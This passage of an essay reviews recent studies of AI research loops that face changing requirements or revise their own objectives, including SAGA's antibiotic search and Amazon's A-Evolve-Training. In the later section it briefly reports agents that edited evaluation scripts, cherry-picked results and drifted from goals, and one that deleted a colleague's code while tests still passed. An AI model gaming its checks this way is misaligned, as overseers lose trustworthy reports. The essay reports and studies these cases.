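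So something in the old conversation was hurting performance. The control doesn't show whether it was the old test results, the old plans or the superseded messages. Final scores were still only 10.9% to 17.5%, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

Deleting a research loop's history is a poor general remedy when requirements change. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their experience from one machine-learning task to the next with agents that started afresh. All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience, but their final results did not consistently improve. A loop would do better to discard only what the change has invalidated, which requires knowing what each conclusion depended on.

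A laboratory loop shows how a few invalid results can steer a search. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up and supervises experiments, while a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation usually picks the next one from the results so far. In one campaign, the agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at 65°. Its program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, an extremely bad result. One suggested mixture had more ethanol than the equipment could prepare, so the program recorded it as 180°. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol.

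After the agent corrected the upper limit on ethanol, two measurements failed at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best mixtures found so far. A light had shifted slightly and interfered with the camera, but the program again recorded the failures as 180°, which steered the search away from a promising region. When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement is missing data, not a bad result. It proposed restarting with the 18 valid measurements, and the operator agreed. The best angle fell from 71.4° at the start to 67.8°, still outside the target range. The agent found and corrected a problem that its own program had caused, which counts against the idea that agents can't question their records.

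### Earlier design choices

In *SlopCodeBench* (March 2026), an agent writes a program and then extends it several times, without seeing the tests or later requirements in advance. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python code for fixed text or simple patterns. Later stages add other programming languages and searches based on the structure of the code. An agent that wrote its first version around Python and text patterns may have to rewrite much of it, while one that separated the language-specific parts can extend its existing code.

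Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on 36 problems with 196 stages in total. No agent passed every stage of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because a single early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when tests from earlier stages were excluded, and 66.8% when only the tests of main functions counted.

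Across all the models, the pass rate on main functions fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Old messages can't explain the fall, because the agent keeps no conversation history. The fall could come from the design that agents inherit from earlier stages, or the later stages may be harder. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give agents a well-designed program at a late stage and see whether they did better than with the one they wrote.

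The researchers did measure how the code deteriorated. They define erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}{\sum_{f} CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}},$$

where $CC(f)$ is the number of independent paths through function $f$ and $L(f)$ is its length in lines. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages as the agent kept adding special cases.

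Yet erosion hardly predicted failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next stage was −0.018, compared with −0.212 for program length. An instruction to write cleaner code cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Untidy code therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low scores. A bad design can still block a requirement, as in the search tool, but the erosion measure doesn't reliably detect such designs.

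### Instructions that no longer apply

*SpecPath*, from August 2026, tests how instructions that have since been replaced affect an agent's work. In one task, a program retrieves passwords and similar secrets. If a required secret is missing, the program should report an error, and if an optional one is missing, it should return a default value. Some agents received exactly these rules. Others first received an older instruction, then a message that replaced it with these rules. Further versions repeated the rules, split them across messages, or added a temporary rule and later cancelled it. In every version, the final rules were the same, and the agent read all the messages before starting work.

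Wu and colleagues ran five such tasks with seven models in two harnesses. Agents averaged 78.8% with the direct instructions and 78.7% with the other four versions. Agents that had to discard a replaced rule scored 81.1%, slightly more than those that never saw the rule.

Gains and losses could cancel out in the averages, so the researchers also looked at 100 sets of runs in which the agent had succeeded with the direct instructions. In 35 of these sets, it failed with at least one of the other versions. Chance variation between runs could produce a similar number. An agent with a 90% chance of passing any run, whatever the history, would fail at least one of four runs 34% of the time.

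The pattern of failures doesn't suggest that old instructions caused them either. Repeating the rules led to 19 failures, cancelling a temporary rule to 13, splitting the rules across messages to 11 and replacing an old rule to only eight. In one run of the secrets task, an agent did keep the behaviour it had been told to abandon, but the study gives little reason to think this is common when the instructions are short and the agent sees all of them before it writes any code.

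This also affects how to interpret the gain from deleting old conversation in *SWE-Shift*. The agents in that study had already been working for some time, so their conversation included their own plans and observations. Those may do more harm than a superseded instruction, though none of these experiments compares the two directly.

### Valid work that the agent destroys

Agents sometimes meet a new requirement by removing something they should have kept. In one *SWE-Shift* scenario, an agent is repairing Django, a framework for building websites, when a colleague adds a shared rule for deciding when two database operations can cancel each other out. GPT-5.6 Sol first used the rule in its repair, then deleted it and wrote a direct comparison instead. All 39 original tests passed, but a separate check showed that the colleague's rule was missing.

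A research loop that scored versions by those 39 tests would have kept this one. The tests could not detect the loss because they were written before the colleague's work. An acceptance rule protects valid work only if the evaluator checks for it, and each change can add something that needs a new check.

Feng and colleagues measured losses of this kind over several stages. Of the requirements that had been working and were tested again, 11.4% failed a later check. Their design detects such losses well because every old requirement still applies and is tested through to the end. It doesn't show whether the new requests caused the losses, since an agent can also break a working feature while repairing an unrelated fault.

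### Research loops that carried on after a change

Some loops have adapted successfully. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, describe Sara, an agent that uses Bayesian optimisation to choose its experiments. In a simulated study of language-model training, Sara was searching for the lowest loss within a fixed limit on computing. Partway through, the instructor asked for the best loss at every level of computing instead. Sara made computing a second objective rather than a limit, revised the remaining constraints and switched to a method that searches for good trade-offs. It did not restart or discard any results, because the log stored each trial's loss separately from the computing it used, much as RankEvolve's database stored each program's latency.

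*La Agente Óptima* contains a similar case with real chemicals. The agent was optimising a reaction for both yield and economical use of materials and light. After 20 valid experiments, the best yield was 48.5%, and the operator then decided that only yield mattered. The agent carried all the earlier results into a new campaign, and the next experiment reached a yield of 58.8%. The agent's measure of economy fell from 82.5 to 74.4, as expected when the loop no longer rewards it.

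Both are single demonstrations in which a person clearly announced the change and the loop had already measured everything the new goal required. They show that loops don't always break when requirements change, but not what happens when old measurements lose their meaning, as happened when Karpathy changed the training data for nanochat.

Möller and colleagues also report a case in which the agent changed how the problem was described. It was designing porous materials to separate two gases, and treated the shape of the framework and its two kinds of building block as independent choices. Most combinations turned out to be impossible to build, so the agent stopped spending its budget on them, listed the combinations that fit together, and continued with its earlier successes as evidence. The results improved only modestly, but the agent had found a fault in its description of the problem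 instead of just tuning its choices within that description.

### Failure or decline

Many single runs fail after requirements change, but the overall effect depends heavily on the kind of change. In *SWE-Shift*, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell by 63% after a change, a severe but not total loss. When a user added valid code in the part of the program that the agent was editing, Claude Fable 5.1 achieved paired success in 60.8% of cases. When a hidden constraint came to light, it achieved 16.2%, and 13 of the 17 systems scored zero. Adding requirements in stages produced no decline compared with giving them at the outset.

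Stronger models do better after requirements change mostly because they do better in general. Of the cases GPT-6 Astra completed without a change, it also completed 30.2% with one. Kimi-K2.6 completed fewer than a third as many cases without a change, but it also completed 34.6% of those with one. This share was between 21% and 35% for 15 of the 17 systems. General progress may therefore raise scores after a change without making agents much more adaptable, though GPT-6 Astra's share was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 23.9%.

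Longer projects could go better or worse than these tests, because *SWE-Shift* makes one change per run and a project lasting weeks may have many. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests whether agents revise their strategy when an assumption about their environment fails. It warns that recovering from a prepared change doesn't show that an agent can reliably adapt to several changes or in very long tasks.

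The four coding benchmarks also don't show how well people would do, because none of them gave human developers the same tasks. A developer who returned to a half-finished repair might also miss an outdated test result or delete a colleague's function. Orlanski and colleagues compared their agents' programs with 473 public software projects and found twice as much erosion in the agents' code. But that comparison covers only code quality, and the projects' developers did not have to extend the benchmark's programs or pass its hidden tests.

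The chemistry study compares the agent with people over whole campaigns, not in how they respond to a change in requirements. With the same spending on materials, a human-directed campaign reached a yield of 63.9%, against the agent's 58.8%.

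## Loops that revise their own objectives

In the experiments on changing requirements, the change always came from outside the loop. Some recent systems instead have an outer loop that writes new objectives for the inner loop.

### Two levels of search

Let $f_k$ be the objective in round $k$, with higher scores better. The inner loop looks for

$$x_k = \arg\max_x f_k(x).$$

The outer loop then examines $x_k$ and the other leading candidates, and writes $f_{k+1}$.

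The outer loop also needs a way to tell whether $f_{k+1}$ is better than $f_k$. The objectives can't settle this themselves, because each one favours its own winner. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimisation models, therefore adds an external evaluation $\Phi$, such as a laboratory experiment. If $\lambda$ describes the objective and $\Psi$ is the score that the inner loop uses, an ideal outer loop solves

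$$\max_\lambda \Phi(\lambda, x^*(\lambda)) \quad\text{where}\quad x^*(\lambda) \in \arg\max_x \Psi(x,\lambda).$$

An agent that writes new objectives only approximates this, because it tries a few and relies on its own judgment to choose between them. If $\Phi$ were quick and inexpensive to evaluate, the inner loop could optimise it directly and the outer loop would be unnecessary. The design is useful when $\Phi$ is slow or expensive to evaluate, as in drug research, where a program can score thousands of molecules but a laboratory may be able to test only a few dozen.

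Many outer loops don't change the objective. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), the outer loop writes code that changes how the inner loop searches. The outer loop in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) rewrites the whole inner agent, including its rule for keeping candidates. A fixed rule selects among the rewritten agents using a private score, which the inner agent can't optimise directly. The agent in *Organon* (2026) is allowed to rewrite its internal evaluation, but not the function that scores the task. It revised itself on all 21 tasks, typically 11 times per run. These systems find better ways to pursue a given aim, so they are compatible with the claim that a loop needs a fixed problem definition. A system that rewrites its objective is a harder test of that claim.

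### SAGA and the search for an antibiotic

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, present a system called SAGA. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language and may add initial objectives. SAGA then repeats four steps.

1. The planner compares the current results with the goal and proposes objectives, each with a direction (maximise or minimise) and usually a weight.
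2. The implementer turns each objective into a program that computes a score. It looks for existing methods on the web, writes the code and tests it. If it can't find a reliable way to compute the score, it asks the planner for a different objective.
3. The optimizer, which is the inner loop, searches for candidates that score well.
4. The analyzer looks for trends in the scores and flaws in the best candidates, then reports to the planner or stops the search.

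SAGA can run with three levels of human involvement. In co-pilot mode, scientists review both the new objectives and the analysis. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis. In autopilot mode, SAGA runs without them.

Du and colleagues used SAGA to look for an antibiotic against *E. coli*. The first objectives included high predicted activity against the bacteria, low predicted toxicity to human cells and little resemblance to known antibiotics. The optimizer multiplied the scores, so a molecule that scored near zero on one objective could not make up for it with high scores on the others.

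In autopilot mode, the analyzer found that the molecules with the highest predicted activity tended to be less drug-like, meaning their properties were less like those of existing drugs. Many also contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner responded by adding a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness. An expert later confirmed that the stability score was sound. The next molecules combined high predicted activity with better drug-likeness.

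For comparison, Du and colleagues ran the optimizer alone with the first objectives fixed, and its molecules were much less drug-like on average. The evaluation metrics were hidden from SAGA during the search, but they included drug-likeness, which the fixed version had never tried to improve. The comparison shows that SAGA can find a missing requirement, with some help from a goal description that already asked for practical molecules. It doesn't show that SAGA would beat a chemist who included drug-likeness from the start. SAGA's objectives also improved the results of REINVENT4, a conventional molecule generator, which suggests that much of the benefit came from better objectives, regardless of how they were found.

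The team then had 28 of SAGA's molecules made and tested. Four of them blocked more than 80% of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four, compound 8, did little harm to two types of human cell at the lowest dose that stopped the bacteria. That dose was also 128 micrograms per millilitre, so compound 8 is an early-stage discovery that still needs to become more potent. But the laboratory tests didn't include molecules from the fixed version, so they can't show whether revising the objectives helped.

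A second application tested an objective more directly. SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. The team tested 24 of them, and three attached. SAGA's combined score ranked these three significantly above the others ($p = 0.03$), while no standard metric did so alone. Three successes are very few, and a simple average of the standard metrics might have worked as well.

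*Can AI Scientists Discover Better Drugs?*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a stronger drug result from a system that uses SAGA. The system designed an antibiotic four times as potent against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, as a lead compound designed by people. It also builds its own models to predict molecules' properties, so it is unclear how much SAGA's changing objectives contributed.

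### Forty-two objectives that vote

SAGA's planner decides which objectives to use in each round. The system in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, from June 2026, keeps a growing collection of objectives and combines them by voting. Its task was to design programs that solve 3-SAT puzzles. Solving such a puzzle means setting each of $N$ variables to true or false so that many conditions, such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", are all satisfied.

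Choosing an objective is difficult here because a solver that is fast with 100 variables may be useless with 1,000, and testing every design on large puzzles would take too much computation. Agents running GPT-5.2 therefore wrote objectives as well as solvers. The final archive held 414 solver designs and 42 objectives, including one objective written by a person.

To compare two objectives, the system checks how similarly they rank the designs. It uses Kendall's rank correlation,

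$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of designs that both objectives put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. An objective's weight is its median correlation with the others, or zero if the median is negative. The weight also shrinks by 10% with each round of age.

This example has four designs and four objectives of the same age.

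| Objective | Ranking, best first | Median correlation | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | 0.33 | 25% |
| 3 | A, B, D, C | 0.33 | 25% |
| 4 | D, C, B, A | −0.67 | 0% |

The system then averages each design's positions using these weights. Design A comes first with an average position of 1.25, followed by B with 1.75, C with 3.25 and D with 3.75.

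Voting can expose a misleading objective. A human-written objective ranked solver designs by predicting their speed on large puzzles from their results on smaller ones. It put design 247 second, although nobody had tested that design on puzzles with more than 320 variables. Design 340 had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables but ranked only sixth. The combined vote put design 340 first and design 247 in 172nd place.

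But a majority can be wrong. If objectives 1 to 3 in the example measured speed on small puzzles and only objective 4 measured speed on large ones, the vote would discard the only useful objective. In the actual system, a group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the weight. Another agent could adjust the weights after comparing the objectives with the research goal. This agent gave more weight to performance on large puzzles, but the group's share rose to 90%.

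The number of steps the original solver needed grew roughly as $N^{2.51}$, where $N$ is the number of variables, so doubling $N$ multiplied the steps by 5.7. For design 340, the number grew roughly as $N^{1.46}$, so doubling $N$ multiplied it by only 2.8. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, design 340 typically needed 655,000 steps. A tuned version of the original had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million steps, so design 340 was more than 38 times as efficient by this measure. The number of steps isn't the same as running time, and at the largest sizes both solvers slowed down more than these formulas predict.

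The researchers also ran the search with different objectives. Every run started from a solver that could handle puzzles with 453 variables. The table shows the largest puzzles that a solver from each run could usually solve.

| Objective | Largest puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Changing objectives, original search | 1,810 variables |
| Changing objectives, new run | 1,280 |
| Changing objectives, without the agent that adjusts weights | 905 |
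| The human-written objective, fixed, first run | 2,560 |
| The same, second run | 640 |
| One objective written by a language model, fixed | 905 |
| Two poorly chosen objectives, fixed | 453 |

A run with a fixed objective produced the best result and the fastest solver, which needed about 497,000 steps at the largest size. But the second run with the same objective did much worse, and there are too few runs to say whether fixed or evolving objectives are more reliable. The runs with poorly chosen objectives made no progress, although they were shorter. The evolving system had access to the good human-written objective from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could recover from a bad one.

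### The training loop that distrusted its metric

*A-Evolve-Training*, by a team at Amazon, describes the clearest case of a loop that detected a problem with its metric. The loop tried to improve the reasoning of a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model and entered the results in a public contest. In each of four rounds, seven of eight agents tried different changes to the data and training method, and the eighth reran the baseline to measure noise. Another agent read the results and wrote the instructions for the next round. Each agent had an internal development score, and the loop checked the contest's leaderboard after each round.

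| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, the agents worked on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The loop then gave these puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not, so the puzzles were evidently not limiting the model's leaderboard score.

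For the fourth round, the loop stopped trying to raise the development score and searched for changes that might lower it but improve the leaderboard result, such as a different balance of puzzle types. The final score of 0.86 ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

The Amazon team concludes that the loop "changed what counted as evidence". This is fair, but people had written rules that the agents could read but not change. These rules made the leaderboard authoritative and required the loop to monitor the gap between the two scores, so it did not have to discover that the development score was only a proxy. The loop did work out which puzzles caused the gap, test its explanation and write a better search policy. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of recursive self-improvement, also place the result within an objective and search space that people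 had specified.

The gain from the new policy was also only 0.01, in a single campaign. The loop had checked the leaderboard in every round, so the final score isn't a fresh test.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) gives better evidence that this kind of revision improves results. It compares two post-training loops with the same starting data and training method and a similar data budget. One always chose its experiments based on the same observations of the model, while the other could change what it observed. The loop that could change its observations averaged 73.7 on the final benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for the other loop on the same benchmarks.

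### What stayed fixed

All three of the systems that revised their objectives or metrics relied on something they did not revise.

| System | What the outer loop changed | What stayed fixed | How the researchers judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA (antibiotics) | Objectives, their weights and the code that scores them | The stated goal, and the restriction to small molecules and computable scores | Hidden metrics, then laboratory tests |
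| 3-SAT solvers | Objectives and their weights | The stated goal, the type of puzzle and the testing schedule | Puzzle size and number of steps |
| *A-Evolve-Training* | The search policy and its use of the development score | The starting code, the rules and the contest | The leaderboard |

The fixed parts limited what the loops could learn. The outer loop in the 3-SAT study refined its measure of success many times, but all 42 objectives ranked solvers on the same type of puzzle, which the researchers had built around a hidden solution. On random puzzles with 640 variables that were not built this way, design 340 needed about 124,000 steps, while the tuned original needed 71,000.

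Still, these systems count against the claim that a loop needs a fixed ontology from start to finish. SAGA added metabolic stability to the properties it measured and kept working. When designing a process to separate alcohol from water, it began with purity as the only objective. The inner loop produced plant designs with useless equipment, and SAGA then added objectives for cost and the flow of materials. For magnets, it introduced a measure of supply risk different from the one the researchers had given it.

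These additions were all familiar concepts in their fields. None of the systems had to invent a concept or decide what its goal meant after one of the goal's terms no longer had a clear meaning, as the diamond-making agent had to when it discovered that atoms have parts.

### The regress argument

A critic can reply that the outer loop only moves the fixed part up a level. The outer loop needs a standard for choosing $f_{k+1}$ over $f_k$. If that standard is fixed, the system still depends on a fixed measure, and if a third loop revises it, that loop needs its own standard, and so on. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* accepts a version of this point, that optimising the objective "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level". It uses a collection of objectives to try to avoid relying on any single one, but someone still has to decide that agreement between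 them is worth following.

The regress argument shows that revising an objective requires a standard, but this is true for people as well as loops. A chemist who abandons a measure of potency does so because of a broader aim, such as curing infections. That aim can also change, usually more slowly, when the chemist learns something or the funder's priorities shift. Chemists can do research despite this regress, so it doesn't prove that loops can't.

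The higher standard also doesn't need to be a number. In SAGA, it is a few sentences about the molecules the scientists want. This lets the planner add requirements that nobody listed, but it also allows mistakes, since many different scores could count as measures of "safe". The planner's interpretation of a vague goal can drift even if the wording stays the same.

A loop does not have to keep the same thing fixed forever. *A-Evolve-Training* could revise its threshold for accepting a result while the leaderboard stayed the same. Someone could later check whether the leaderboard predicts performance in real use, and replace it if it doesn't.

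Unlike these systems, though, people can question their highest aims and be persuaded to change them. The researchers did not let their systems change the overall goal, so the results don't show how well current agents would do this. Early trials of the 3-SAT system give a reason for caution, because agents with fewer restrictions drifted from the goal, edited the evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results.

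A more capable agent might not need a separate outer loop, because it could search over the objective, the measurements and the solution together. In *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, an essay on AI for science, Moskowitz accepts that this may happen eventually, but argues that such a search would get little feedback and get it late. Keeping two levels makes it easier to tell whether a failure came from a poor solution or a poor objective, and to check changes to the objective more strictly. But this is an argument about efficiency and control, and it doesn't show that a single search must fail.

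### Where a revision should come from

A person, a second model or an experiment can give the outer loop a reason to change the objective. SAGA's three modes allow a rough comparison between people and models. When SAGA designed DNA sequences that switch genes on in liver cells, its autopilot mode was about as good as the human-guided modes at targeting the right cells, and better on diversity and stability. When it designed chemical plants, the results varied more when people were less involved. These comparisons use computed scores, so they would not show any advantage people have in judging things the scores leave out. A person can also decide to pursue a different goal, a choice that SAGA's analysis could not settle.

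A second model is cheaper and always available. Amazon's Criticizer redirected a stalled search this way, although it did not change the metric. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a similar "Kuhn agent", named after the philosopher of scientific revolutions, which receives new ways to frame the problem when progress stops. But models can make the same mistakes. All the agents in the 3-SAT study ran on one model, so agreement between their objectives was weak evidence that the objectives were right. Models are also too optimistic about which research proposals are sound, as Chen and colleagues report from a test of twelve leading models on 1,099 proposals.

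Real-world feedback doesn't depend on a model's or a person's existing assumptions. Moskowitz's main example is a trial of two drugs for people who had survived a heart attack. Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected suppressing those beats to save lives. The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs had died of heart-rhythm problems, against 16 on a placebo. A loop that scored drugs by how well they suppressed irregular beats would have ranked both highly, and a second model trained on the same medical literature might have ranked them the same way.

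The trial also shows the limits of such feedback. It was slow, people died, and it showed that the proxy was wrong without identifying a better one. Moskowitz therefore suggests optimising an easily measured proxy most of the time and regularly checking it against evidence closer to the real aim. The checks should continue even when the proxy is improving, because the heart drugs looked successful by their proxy. If a check fails, the outer loop has to determine whether to search longer, change the objective or develop a new test.

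None of the three main systems does all of this. *A-Evolve-Training* comes closest because it checks a leaderboard after every round, but a leaderboard is itself a proxy for useful reasoning. SAGA's laboratory results came after the search and were not used to revise its objectives, which Du and colleagues describe as a next step. Moskowitz would let such a system revise its proxies, but would require an authorised process outside the system for changes to its ultimate purpose and safety limits. Otherwise, a loop that fails to reach its goal could switch to an easier one and count that as success.
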